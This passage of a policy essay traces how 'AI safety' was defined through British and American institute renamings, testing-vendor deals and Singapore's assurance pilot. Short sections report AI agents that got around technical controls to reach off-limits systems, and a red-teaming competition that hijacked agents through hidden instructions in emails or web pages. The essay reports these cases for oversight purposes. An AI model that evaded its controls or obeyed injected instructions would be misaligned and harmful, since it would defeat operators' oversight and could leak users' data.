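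The roadmap also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. The money is for tools that address the risks of "high-capability AI systems", which is surprising for a programme concerned mostly with everyday products. The government justified this by saying AI that could match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks looked increasingly likely in the near future. In its previous grant competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, DSIT had awarded a little over £500,000 to four teams working on bias audits.

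Most of the new money appears to have gone to NPL, a public laboratory, which announced a Centre for AI Measurement in January 2026. UKTN's *National Physical Laboratory to establish £10m AI measurement centre* (2026) puts the cost at £10 million, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the £11 million fund. If both are right, only about £1 million is left for everybody else. A notice on Find a Tender, the government's contracts website, records a direct award to NPL, without a competition, for four years from April 2026.

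The centre must speed up the creation of testing tools and help companies validate new assurance products, but its research is to focus on highly capable systems, according to another notice (Find a Tender, 2026). It invited evidence until 9 October on which testing problems to address first, as Crick (2026) explained in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*. Crick's own concern was with product testing, where a result from one dataset may not apply to a buyer's data, staff and working methods.

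### How "safety" reached the market

The institute had a broad remit from the start. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, founded it in 2023, a year before DSIT measured the assurance market. He said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, as The Independent later reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Sunak widened the term "AI safety" to include social harms, but he did not mention whether products give correct answers.

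DSIT's November 2024 market study mixed the vocabularies of the two programmes. Under a heading about collaboration with the AI Safety Institute, DSIT promised more money for the institute's grants on systemic safety and for the assurance industry. It also said it would explore other options for "growing the domestic AI safety market", possibly including capital investment. Elsewhere in the study, DSIT calls the industry the "AI assurance market", and it does not explain the change.

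The drafters may have meant the whole assurance industry and taken the word "safety" from the institute's name in the heading. In that case, the AI safety market had just expanded to include companies that test banking chatbots. Or they may have meant only the companies that evaluate frontier models or build safeguards for them, which would leave the scope of the market unchanged.

The press release of the same day linked the subjects more openly. Its opening lines announce that the market for trustworthy AI will grow six-fold and that Britain has signed an "AI safety agreement" with Singapore, whose own programmes also cover application testing. But the text distinguishes the market, which consists of businesses that help organisations use AI, from the agreement, which commits two government institutes to joint research and work on shared policies and standards. The release also mentions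 the first meeting of what its members then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A reader who saw only the headline could easily think the market and the institutes were parts of one project.

In July 2024 *Assuring growth*, a paper from the Social Market Foundation think tank, described a single global market for "AI assurance technologies" that included alignment and security as well as auditing and authentication, and that would be worth $276 billion by 2030. It named the AI Safety Institute as one of Britain's advantages in that market. DSIT's phrase four months later is consistent with this view, but the resemblance is too general to prove that DSIT's drafters took it from the paper.

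### The renaming of February 2025

Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He said his department was dealing with those matters through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance.

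Kyle officially separated the institute from the assurance programme and assigned bias to the latter. He did not mention accuracy, reliability or staying on topic in his letter. Product QA had apparently never been part of the institute's remit, so he did not need to remove it.

Ministers also said that nothing much was changing. In the written statement that accompanied the letter, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said the name reflected the priorities that the team had "always focussed on". This is hard to reconcile with Sunak's launch, when bias and misinformation were among the risks listed. The claim is easier to defend if it means where most of the effort had gone.

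The change also broadened the institute's work in some ways. Kyle set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes that include fraud. Much fraud needs only a cheap, ordinary model, so "security" here includes harms well below frontier risk. The institute also kept some interest in social questions. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's website still featured its research on how conversational AI persuades people, and described the institute's goal as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial".

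The best-known objections came from people who wanted social harms kept in the remit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" to see bias cut from it. He said the government had promised to tackle such harms through its institute, and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the decision a "disappointing downgrade" of ethical considerations.

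Later events made Birtwistle's question more pressing. Kyle had said his department was handling bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the assurance programme. The Challenge ended in March 2025, the month after his letter, and the assurance programme's next fund was for highly capable systems. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. It found that many regulators were responsible for some AI harms, but no single body co-ordinated them.

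### Loss of control after the renaming

The new name might have been a bigger problem for research on loss of control. If security means protection against deliberate attack, as Lin and colleagues define it, a model that escapes its operators without anybody intending it is a safety problem, and a security institute could reasonably have left it to somebody else. Kyle ruled this out, though only near the end of his letter. Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this.

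The research continued. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lists strengthening "security and alignment" before models are released among the institute's purposes. He cited the institute's tests of the longest cyber tasks that frontier models can reliably complete. That length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the most recent models were well ahead of the trend.

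The same statement contains awkward evidence that the institute works with autonomous systems. Over the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. Across these incidents, agents got around technical controls and reached real systems that should have been off limits. Narayan said the institute had deliberately enabled internet access in its own case. The institute stopped that work, investigated and published the results. It is now tightening limits on internet access and monitoring its tests in real time.

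By October the government was using the term itself. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers promised to consider "AI loss of control risk" when strengthening protections for essential services such as hospitals. These documents show that the work continued after the renaming, but none breaks down the institute's staff or budget by subject, so they don't show whether the work's share of the institute's effort rose or fell.

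### Did the market redefine safety?

Some evidence supports the idea that the assurance market redefined "AI safety" in Britain. DSIT wrote about an "AI safety market" and advertised the market and a safety agreement in the same announcement. Vendors also had access to officials, and the 2025 roadmap drew on round tables with industry and assurance providers. Several of the roadmap's themes are ones a vendor would likely raise, such as testers' difficulty getting information from clients.

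The order of events counts against it. The assurance programme had its own vocabulary two years before the institute existed, and most of the business people DSIT interviewed did not call this work "safety". Sunak widened the institute's remit early on, to cover bias and misinformation. The institute did not later take on the checking of ordinary products. According to the roadmap, the institute's scope is security risks from advanced AI and evaluations by developers, "as opposed to assurance across the entire AI value chain".

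The market's label also seems to have followed the institute's name. In November 2024, when the institute still had "Safety" in its title, DSIT wrote of a "domestic AI safety market". In September 2025, after the renaming, the roadmap praised British expertise in "AI security and assurance" and did not use the phrase "AI safety". DSIT's press release for the launch, *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*, promised an "AI trust industry". Vendors such as Intertek were adopting "safety" that same year, so DSIT would probably have kept the word if they had been steering its language, though this evidence comes from only a few documents.

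The other reading, that two programmes shared a word until ministers separated their remits, fits the record better. But the work has moved closer together since then, mostly because methods and concerns from frontier testing have spread into the assurance programme. The fund for highly capable systems is one example. Another is that the roadmap points to secure enclaves as a solution when companies will not show testers their confidential data. The institute piloted these protected computing environments for AI evaluation with the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The institute is also among the bodies that NPL's centre will bring together, according to Think Digital Partners' *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (2026).

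DSIT used much the same argument for both programmes, before and after the institute was renamed. In March 2025, a few weeks after the renaming, it said a round of the institute's security grants would increase public confidence, economic growth and the adoption of AI. It had made almost the same case for assurance the previous November. DSIT's wish for businesses to use more AI did more to bring the two programmes together than any vendor's definition of safety.

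### After the break-up of DSIT

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT within days. The institute and AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). According to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026), responsibility for AI adoption in the wider economy went to the business department. The official fact sheet does not mention assurance. In August, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reported that Onwurah had written to ministers because they had still not confirmed where DSIT's teams would go. If assurance followed adoption, it and the institute are now in separate departments.

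The institute has gained influence but no powers, so it cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access resumed after 17 days. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the institute is not a regulator. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims.

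The committee's report, subtitled *AI safety and security*, deals mainly with cyberattacks, biological weapons, and AI agents that break out of test environments. Twenty-one months after ministers removed "safety" from the institute's name, MPs were using the word mainly for frontier risk. They treated assurance as a potential export industry for Britain.

Burnham made frontier risk a personal priority on 30 November, when he answered questions from senior MPs (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He quoted a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. The institute believed that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though it "remain[ed] highly uncertain". Burnham proposed four principles for international discussion: human control at every level, openness from developers about risks, independent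 verification, and the use of AI for good.

The government has also committed far more money to severe risks than to the assurance fund. Narayan's September statement included £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents. That is about ten times the assurance fund, though neither figure covers all government spending on severe risks or on assurance.

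Some commentators want to reunite the two programmes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to anchor the assurance industry by maintaining Inspect, its free software for evaluating models, as a common standard and helping to set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. They concede that this goes beyond the institute's remit and would require a deliberate political decision. They also merge the two programmes' achievements. They credit an ecosystem that grew up around the institute and the 2023 summit with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year, and give as examples the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, and Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models. Those figures come from the 2024 market study, which excluded non-profit bodies. Most of the firms it counted were AI developers and diversified businesses.

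Independent verification may bring the programmes together anyway. In October the Cabinet Office described AI verification as checking whether claims about how developers build and test their systems withstand scrutiny, and promised details of its support in the coming months. This applies assurance, in the accountant's sense, to frontier risk. Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the AI companies, but his principle does not specify whether they would be civil servants from the institute or employees of testing vendors.

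## The United States: from a safety institute to a standards centre

The United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name in June 2025, less than four months after Britain did. By then the American institute had authorised a private company, Scale AI, to test models on its behalf. That agreement is one of the most likely places to find evidence that a government adopted a testing vendor's idea of safety, if any government ever did.

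### One trait among seven

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, nine months before the US government announced a safety institute. Safety is only one of the framework's seven traits of trustworthy AI. Fairness and privacy are two more, validity is paired with reliability, and the other three cover security, accountability and how well people can understand a system's workings. American AI policy therefore already covered product quality assurance, but mostly under headings other than "safe".

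In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, moving "safe" to the front. The order did not directly mention a safety institute, but the institute grew out of it, according to a former senior policy adviser there who was interviewed for a podcast, Frazier, Knight and Patja's *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (2025).

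NIST set up a consortium to support the institute and invited "all organizations interested in AI safety" that could contribute expertise, products, data or models. Jacob Taylor, a senior adviser at the agency, described its job as helping industry manage "the risks inherent in AI products", a phrase broad enough to cover both a misquoted savings rate and a chemical weapon. The rules in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, required applicants to send letters of interest, and those that NIST accepted signed a cooperative research and development agreement. Members also paid $1,000 a year, according to VentureBeat. More than 200 organisations had joined by the launch in February 2024, and NIST later put the number at over 280.

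The consortium's members and their work were both varied. VentureBeat listed guidelines on red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management, safety and security, and watermarking, which marks content as AI-made. "Safety and security" was one of five topics, although the consortium had "safety" in its name. TechRepublic's *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* also listed workforce skills. Cisco and Meta praised the consortium in statements to NIST, and Scale AI joined it. TechRepublic noted that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, was missing.

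NIST chose the consortium's name and tasks before anybody signed up, so vendors did not cause this widening, though they gained from it. On a sales page for public bodies, Scale AI cites its membership as evidence of its commitment to AI safety. On the same page, it offers to measure "AI performance, safety, and reliability", treating the three as different things.

### The agreement with Scale AI

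Scale AI is a San Francisco company that mainly supplies training data to AI developers. In February 2025 the institute made Scale AI the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

Scale AI said that its Safety, Evaluation, and Alignment Lab (SEAL) and the institute would write new tests together. A developer of any size could then ask Scale to run them on its model. Developers could choose whether to take part and whether to share their results with the American institute and its counterparts abroad. Sharing would save them from repeating similar tests in each country. The institute would use the data to inform standards and policy.

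This would have opened officially backed testing to many more companies. Until then, only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements, both in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called these agreements "first-of-their-kind".

Scale also presented the agreement as a saving for governments, though it gave no figure. It said that without outside testers, governments would have to build their own infrastructure, "a costly and time-consuming project" that was unlikely to keep up with demand.

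Neither Scale nor FedScoop said who would pay for the tests. If the developers paid, the tests would be what Groves and colleagues call second-party assurance, with a government institute's name attached. Scale also had other business with the companies it might test. Its sales page lists OpenAI as a user of its evaluation service, and because Scale sells training data, it could profit when a test finds a gap in a model's maths.

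### Tests of safety or of performance

Scale said the tests might cover "math, reasoning, and AI coding" and compared them to college readiness tests. Developers could use the results to improve a model's performance before release. This description does not mention harm.

Knight, the former policy adviser, had become Scale's lead for safety and evaluations by the time of her interview. She said that safety evaluations look at how well a model withstands hostile attacks, and gave maths, coding and logical reasoning as examples of capability evaluations. By her definitions, evaluations in all three subjects in Scale's announcement are tests of capability.

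The scoring supports her classification. A developer would advertise a high score on a college readiness test, but a high score on a test for frontier risk is a warning. One test can serve both purposes if somebody decides in advance how much ability is too much, but Scale's announcement does not mention a threshold.

There is a reasonable case for treating capability as part of safety, because a model that writes good code may also write good malware. Knight recalled that the institute's early priorities were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and models that help to develop other models in harmful ways. Coding and maths scores are relevant to at least the last two. Scale offered its three subjects only as examples, and SEAL had already worked on WMDP, a benchmark of biology and hacking knowledge that people could misuse.

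Scale AI itself weakened this case 15 months later, when it wrote in *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) that general capability benchmarks show whether a model is powerful, but not whether it can help an adversary make a pathogen or attack a power grid. Finding that out takes tests designed for the purpose.

The tests would not have helped the bank much either, because a model can solve hard equations and still quote 4.5% when the figure in the bank's database is 3.5%. Knight argued for a "shift away" from using tests of the underlying model to guarantee the safety of products, because safety depends on who uses a model, how and in what context. Maths and coding scores are therefore ordinary benchmarks of ability, not product QA or direct tests for frontier risk. They looked like safety tests mainly because a safety institute had backed them.

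Scale promised details for interested companies within weeks. In its 2026 post, it cited the partnership as proof that this approach works and said it had developed new evaluation methods with the government. But it did not name any model it had tested under the agreement or give any results, and neither party appears to have published results since.

### The old mandate and the new one

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and remain part of NIST. The right-hand column of the table comes from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The left-hand column relies mostly on Knight's account of the old institute.

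| Subject | AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science of AI safety | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI |
| Methods | Guidelines, research, tests before release | Guidelines on security, voluntary standards, unclassified evaluations |
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats; AI that helps to develop AI | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
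| Private partners | OpenAI and Anthropic, then Scale AI | "Developers and evaluators" |
| Rivals' AI | Not among the priorities that Knight described | Assess its capabilities and adoption, and look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Joint testing with nine other institutes | Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation; secure US dominance of AI standards |

The old institute's argument for safety was already partly commercial. Knight recalled that Gina Raimondo, Lutnick's predecessor, used to say that safety breeds trust, trust spurs adoption and adoption leads to innovation. Lutnick kept the goal of innovation but replaced safety with security. He complained that national security had for too long been an excuse for "censorship and regulations", then promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI secure by "our national security standards".

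The new list keeps most of the severe risks. It does not name radiological and nuclear threats or AI that helps to develop AI, though the words "such as" leave room for them. The requirement that risks be "demonstrable" could matter more. Testers can demonstrate that a model helps with a cyberattack, but loss of control is hard to demonstrate before it happens, so a strict reader could exclude it. The incidents of summer 2026, when AI agents reached real systems that should have been off limits, have made loss of control harder to exclude.

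MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the new centre as a continuation of the institute's core mission. The institute's TRAINS taskforce, which brought together experts from several departments to test models for national-security risks, has kept growing under CAISI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The sharpest break from the institute's work was in foreign policy, where it had been working towards common tests with other countries.

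Neither column of the table includes checking that finished products are accurate, fair or on topic. As in Britain, the government had no product QA to remove from the institute's work.

The new mandate directs CAISI to make voluntary agreements with private-sector "developers and evaluators". Scale's agreement was four months old when the department wrote this. The wording may show that a vendor had made itself part of the system, or it may just describe the agreements the institute already had. Either way, the mandate gives evaluators a role but does not define what counts as safe.

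### How Scale's vocabulary followed its clients

In October 2025 Scale signed a memorandum of understanding with South Korea's institute, which still had "safety" in its name. Scale AI (2025) used the phrase "AI safety" freely in announcing the agreement. The partners planned joint research and red-teaming of frontier models. They also planned to develop "AI safety standards" that would make systems "robust, fair, and transparent", a much broader aim than testing the maths, reasoning and coding covered by the American agreement, and to contribute to policy on implementing South Korea's AI Basic Act.

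That last item is the most direct role in policy that Scale has described anywhere. But a memorandum records only what the partners intend. To show that Scale changed what "safety" means in Korean policy, one would have to find Scale's wording in the guidance that officials later issue under the Act.

Scale was also using the word "safety" less. In *Introducing Scale Labs*, Liu (2026) announced that SEAL's work would continue within a larger research group, Scale Labs, which would also study model capability and how businesses deploy AI. The new name dropped "safety" nine months after the institute's name did. Liu still used the word, saying that Scale was adapting a benchmark called FORTRESS for public bodies as part of "AI safety evaluation". By May 2026, Scale was writing that it had formed its February 2025 partnership with CAISI, although the institute did not have that name in February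 2025. The word "safety" does not appear in that post, which is about national security.

These are only a few documents from one company, but they suggest that Scale chose its words to suit its clients. It wrote about safety when its government partner was a safety institute, and about national security after the partner became a standards centre with a security mandate. One would expect the reverse if Scale had been setting the government's vocabulary.

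### Frontier testing and product testing in May 2026

CAISI continued to test frontier models after the renaming, and this work became much more prominent in 2026. In April Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could write working tools for breaking into well-protected systems. OpenAI soon followed with GPT-5.5-Cyber. Both developers decided themselves who got early access.

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had already completed more than 40 such evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which a tester working for the bank could not get. Experts from across government can take part, and some testing can happen in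 classified settings. The announcement does not name any testing vendor.

The forty evaluations average about two a month since the first agreements in August 2024. Scale had warned that building this capacity inside government would be slow and expensive. The government has built at least some of it, though doing so may have been expensive. Scale also offered tests for developers of any size, a need that CAISI's agreements with a few large companies don't meet.

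CAISI measures performance as well as danger. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, covered overall capabilities first, then cyber capabilities, agent security, and safeguards. CAISI also compared the best American and Chinese models over time. This comparison fits its mandate to assess international competition in AI, which allows it to report general ability without calling it safety.

On 29 May NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name as well. The new NIST AI Consortium is to concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and NIST adds investment and security in its answers to common questions. The consortium has six task groups:

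- The testing and evaluation group drafts standards for checking that AI systems do what their designers specified and are good enough for the job.
- One group prepares tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI.
- The measurement group looks for gaps in the science of evaluation.
- BENGAL, which works with the intelligence agencies' research arm, studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that intelligence analysts can rely on language models.
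- The documentation group writes templates for describing data, models, systems and tests.
- The chemical and biological security group, which NIST is restarting from the old consortium, shares methods for measuring AI's relevance to those threats.

The first group's task is very close to the definition of product QA, so NIST gave the consortium an explicit quality-assurance task in the same announcement that removed "safety" from its name. This would not have helped a vendor that wanted officials to call product QA "AI safety".

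The consortium may still give vendors influence over what counts as a good test. The standards group writes "zero drafts", NIST's term for early versions that stakeholders help prepare and NIST then submits to standards bodies led by the private sector. Any organisation with relevant technical skills can apply to join, and NIST accepts qualified applicants in the order they apply. A vendor's wording could pass from these drafts into an official standard, although that wording would define adequate testing rather than safety.

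### Scale's proposal and the June order

Scale published its national-security proposal on 20 May. The company complained that developers controlled what was tested, how, and what the public learned, and that the US government depended too heavily on them to reveal the risks of their own models. Under Scale's plan, government agencies would choose the risks to examine, such as hacking or dangerous pathogens. Outside evaluators would write and run the tests and report the results to the agencies, which would interpret them and warn whoever needed to prepare. Developers would provide access under formal agreements. Scale called the evaluators "the backbone" of this system and said the plan needed no new law or agency.

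The complaint about developers is fair, but the remedy would create work for Scale. The company wrote that the US government had no standing, independent capability to evaluate models. That is hard to reconcile with CAISI's announcement two weeks earlier, even if Scale meant a larger capability. The proposal is still notable because it comes from a commercial vendor and addresses frontier risk. Banks have little reason to buy tests of whether a model can help someone work with pathogens, but a government does, and Scale designed its offer for that buyer.

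President Trump's executive order followed in early June. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to develop benchmarks for deciding which models count as frontier models, as Roll Call (2026) reported. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, describes a classified process that measures models' advanced cyber capabilities and sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

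The rest of the scheme is voluntary. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), warned that developers might learn little about how officials judge their models and would have limited ability to challenge a decision. The order sets no deadlines for the government's replies.

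As Taft describes it, the threshold covers only part of frontier risk. A model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking might never reach it. The focus of American policy had shifted from safety to security in 2025, and this order narrowed it further to cyber capability.

The order has agencies develop the benchmarks themselves, so it did not adopt the main feature of Scale's plan. Both the order and the plan include voluntary access to models before release, but CAISI had been arranging that since 2024. Security vendors could be among the trusted partners, but the stated purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, not to judge whether a model is safe to release.

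### Disputes over secrecy and access

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not publish the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records, according to Hale (2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

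The government then released 132 pages. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who received them from Protect Democracy, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The White House's cyber office later refused to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

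Allies had trouble too. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Britain's institute temporarily lost access to new American models in September, when Anthropic declined to submit one for the second time in a month.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models for published hacking tests and attackers could learn from them. But it leaves outsiders unable to say much about what the tests mean. They know that the tests examine models for cyberattack risks, but not what counts as passing or whether anyone outside the named agencies helped write the tests. A vendor could have a contract under the framework without the public knowing.

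### Vendors as authors

The clearest case of vendor employees helping to write a NIST text is still the agency's guide to attacks on machine learning, two of whose authors worked for Robust Intelligence and later Cisco. A more recent collaboration concerns agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read, hoping to make it leak data or run malware. Gray Swan, a testing firm, held a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models. At least one attack succeeded against each model.

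CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a paper about the results, on which CAISI, the British institute and several AI developers worked with Gray Swan. Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. CAISI contributed to the method of analysis and will receive competition data to improve its own tests. A vendor has therefore influenced how the government measures AI, in a way that is useful for work on severe risks. CAISI calls the subject security throughout, as does NIST's guide to attacks. In both texts, vendors contributed to the official vocabulary of security, but neither text redefines safety.

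Outside evaluation and federal testing have become popular subjects in Congress. In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In September Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, released principles for regulation that include a federal role in testing. The headline of Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) shows that, regardless of the agencies' names, "AI safety" is still a natural name for this subject in Washington.

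The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers industry plans for outside assessment along with federal bills, executive actions and state proposals, some of which call for private verifiers. No clear public evidence links a testing vendor to the wording of the federal measures, and finding any would require comparing drafts with the companies' submissions. Vendors may not care much whether Congress calls the subject safety, security or quality, because a law that required outside assessment would bring them business either way.

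## Singapore and Japan: safety institutes and the testing of applications

Singapore and Japan kept "safety" in the names of their institutes after Britain and the United States dropped it. Officials in both countries also use the word to describe the testing of finished applications, which the British and American institutes mostly left to others. Singapore has done this most openly. Its officials paired testing vendors with businesses, turned the vendors' experience into official guidance, and now accredit some of the same vendors.

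### A foundation inside the government

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is the Singaporean government's authority for technology and media. The AI Verify Foundation is its non-profit subsidiary and had about 200 member organisations in 2025. DNV and other vendors have joined the Foundation, so it is hard to separate official wording from the industry's in its publications.

In February 2025 Singapore's ministry for digital development (MDDI) announced three projects under the heading "New Initiatives in AI Safety" (*Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, 2025). The first was a pilot in which vendors would test businesses' AI applications. The second was a joint exercise with Japan and other members of the network of safety institutes, which tested whether language models' safeguards work in ten languages. The third was a report on a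 red-teaming challenge in which more than 50 people from nine countries looked for cultural stereotypes in four models.

The ministry was therefore using "AI safety" to describe application testing four months before Intertek launched its "Safe AI" service. It also openly stated the pilot's commercial purpose, which was to "grow the local and international third-party AI assurance markets". Three days after the announcement, Peter Kyle removed "safety" from the British institute's name.

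### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

The Foundation and IMDA ran the pilot from February to May 2025. They matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 testing firms. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including Britain, France and the United States. The testers included Advai, PwC and Resaro, which has headquarters in Singapore and Munich. The deployers included banks, a hospital, an airport and a maker of recruitment software.

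AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) lists five ground rules:

- The application had to use at least one large language model, or a model that also handles other media such as images.
- It had to be live or on its way to launch.
- The exercise had to consist of technical tests, not checks on whether a company had followed its procedures.
- Testers had to examine the application, not just the model underneath it.
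- The tester could not be the organisation that had built or deployed the application.

The Foundation said the pilot was meant to establish testing norms that could feed into future standards, to lay "foundations for a viable assurance market", and to give makers of free and commercial testing software ideas for their products. That software included the Foundation's own toolkit, Moonshot. The second and third aims are industrial policy. A government may reasonably want a supply of competent testers, but these aims made vendors' growth a goal of a programme that the ministry had announced as AI safety.

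### From "AI Safety" to "AI Reliability"

The Foundation used the word "safety" more carefully than the ministry. It wrote that most testing had concentrated on the safety and alignment of models, and that testing needed to shift from the "Safety of Foundation Models" to the "Reliability" of the applications built on them. A diagram in its report pairs models with "AI Safety" and complete systems with "AI Reliability".

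AI Verify Foundation gave two reasons for the shift to testing applications. An application has to work in a particular context, and a hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than a staff helpdesk can. Applications are also more complex than models alone, because developers connect them to databases and other software that can fail too. The foundation therefore considered work on model safety and capability "necessary, but not sufficient" for the quality businesses need.

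This is a good argument about quality, and it holds for the bank's savings chatbot. But the Foundation measured sufficiency only against the goal of getting hospitals, banks and public bodies to adopt generative AI. The argument does not cover the chemical weapon, and it gives no reason to think that work on model safety was nearly finished.

The Foundation kept "safety" and "reliability" separate and asked testers to pay more attention to reliability. The concept-creep account would have predicted that it would stretch "safety" to include reliability. The request is closer to what worries people about dilution, although the Foundation asked for a change in testing and did not propose cutting research budgets.

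The deployers' choices fit the Foundation's description. At least 15 of the 17 prioritized inaccuracy, in which the Foundation included incomplete answers and a lack of robustness. Harmful content and breaches of rules specific to the use case were priorities for nine deployers each, and security and inappropriate disclosure of data for three each. There was no category for dangerous capabilities, though a test of harmful content could include a request for a weapons recipe.

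Most testers used only a few hundred test cases, and many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours on the work. That is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. In a guest article in the Foundation's report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI wrote that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. The arithmetic is wrong. If each random prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering the failure, 10,000 prompts will miss it about 37% of the time (0.9999 to the power of 10,000), and reaching 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000. A guest article is not official guidance, but the mistake is awkward in a report meant to help establish norms of testing.

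### A hospital's colonoscopy summaries

One of the pilot's 17 case studies covered an application that Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital, had built to summarise colonoscopy reports and laboratory reports on the tissue removed. A version of the model Claude, running on a government platform, read both reports and extracted facts such as the number and size of polyps. It then used American clinical guidelines to recommend when the patient should have the next examination.

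According to AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the hospital focused on the risks that the application's summary might get the clinical facts wrong and that its recommendation might depart from the guidelines. The hospital also worried about its existing test, an off-the-shelf score for summary quality. It hoped eventually to run the application without a person checking every case, so it needed a score that agreed with expert judgement.

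Its testing partner was SoftServe, a digital consulting company. They used about 100 anonymised historical reports, for which medical experts had helped to prepare the correct answers. The application normally wrote a paragraph, so the hospital changed its instructions to make it list eight key facts in a fixed format. SoftServe then designed five tests:

- **Facts:** compare the eight facts the application extracted with the experts' answers.
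- **Recommendation:** compare its advice on the next examination with the experts' advice.
- **Consistency of the facts:** check that they do not contradict each other. If the application reports no adenomas (a type of polyp), for example, it should not give a size for the largest one.
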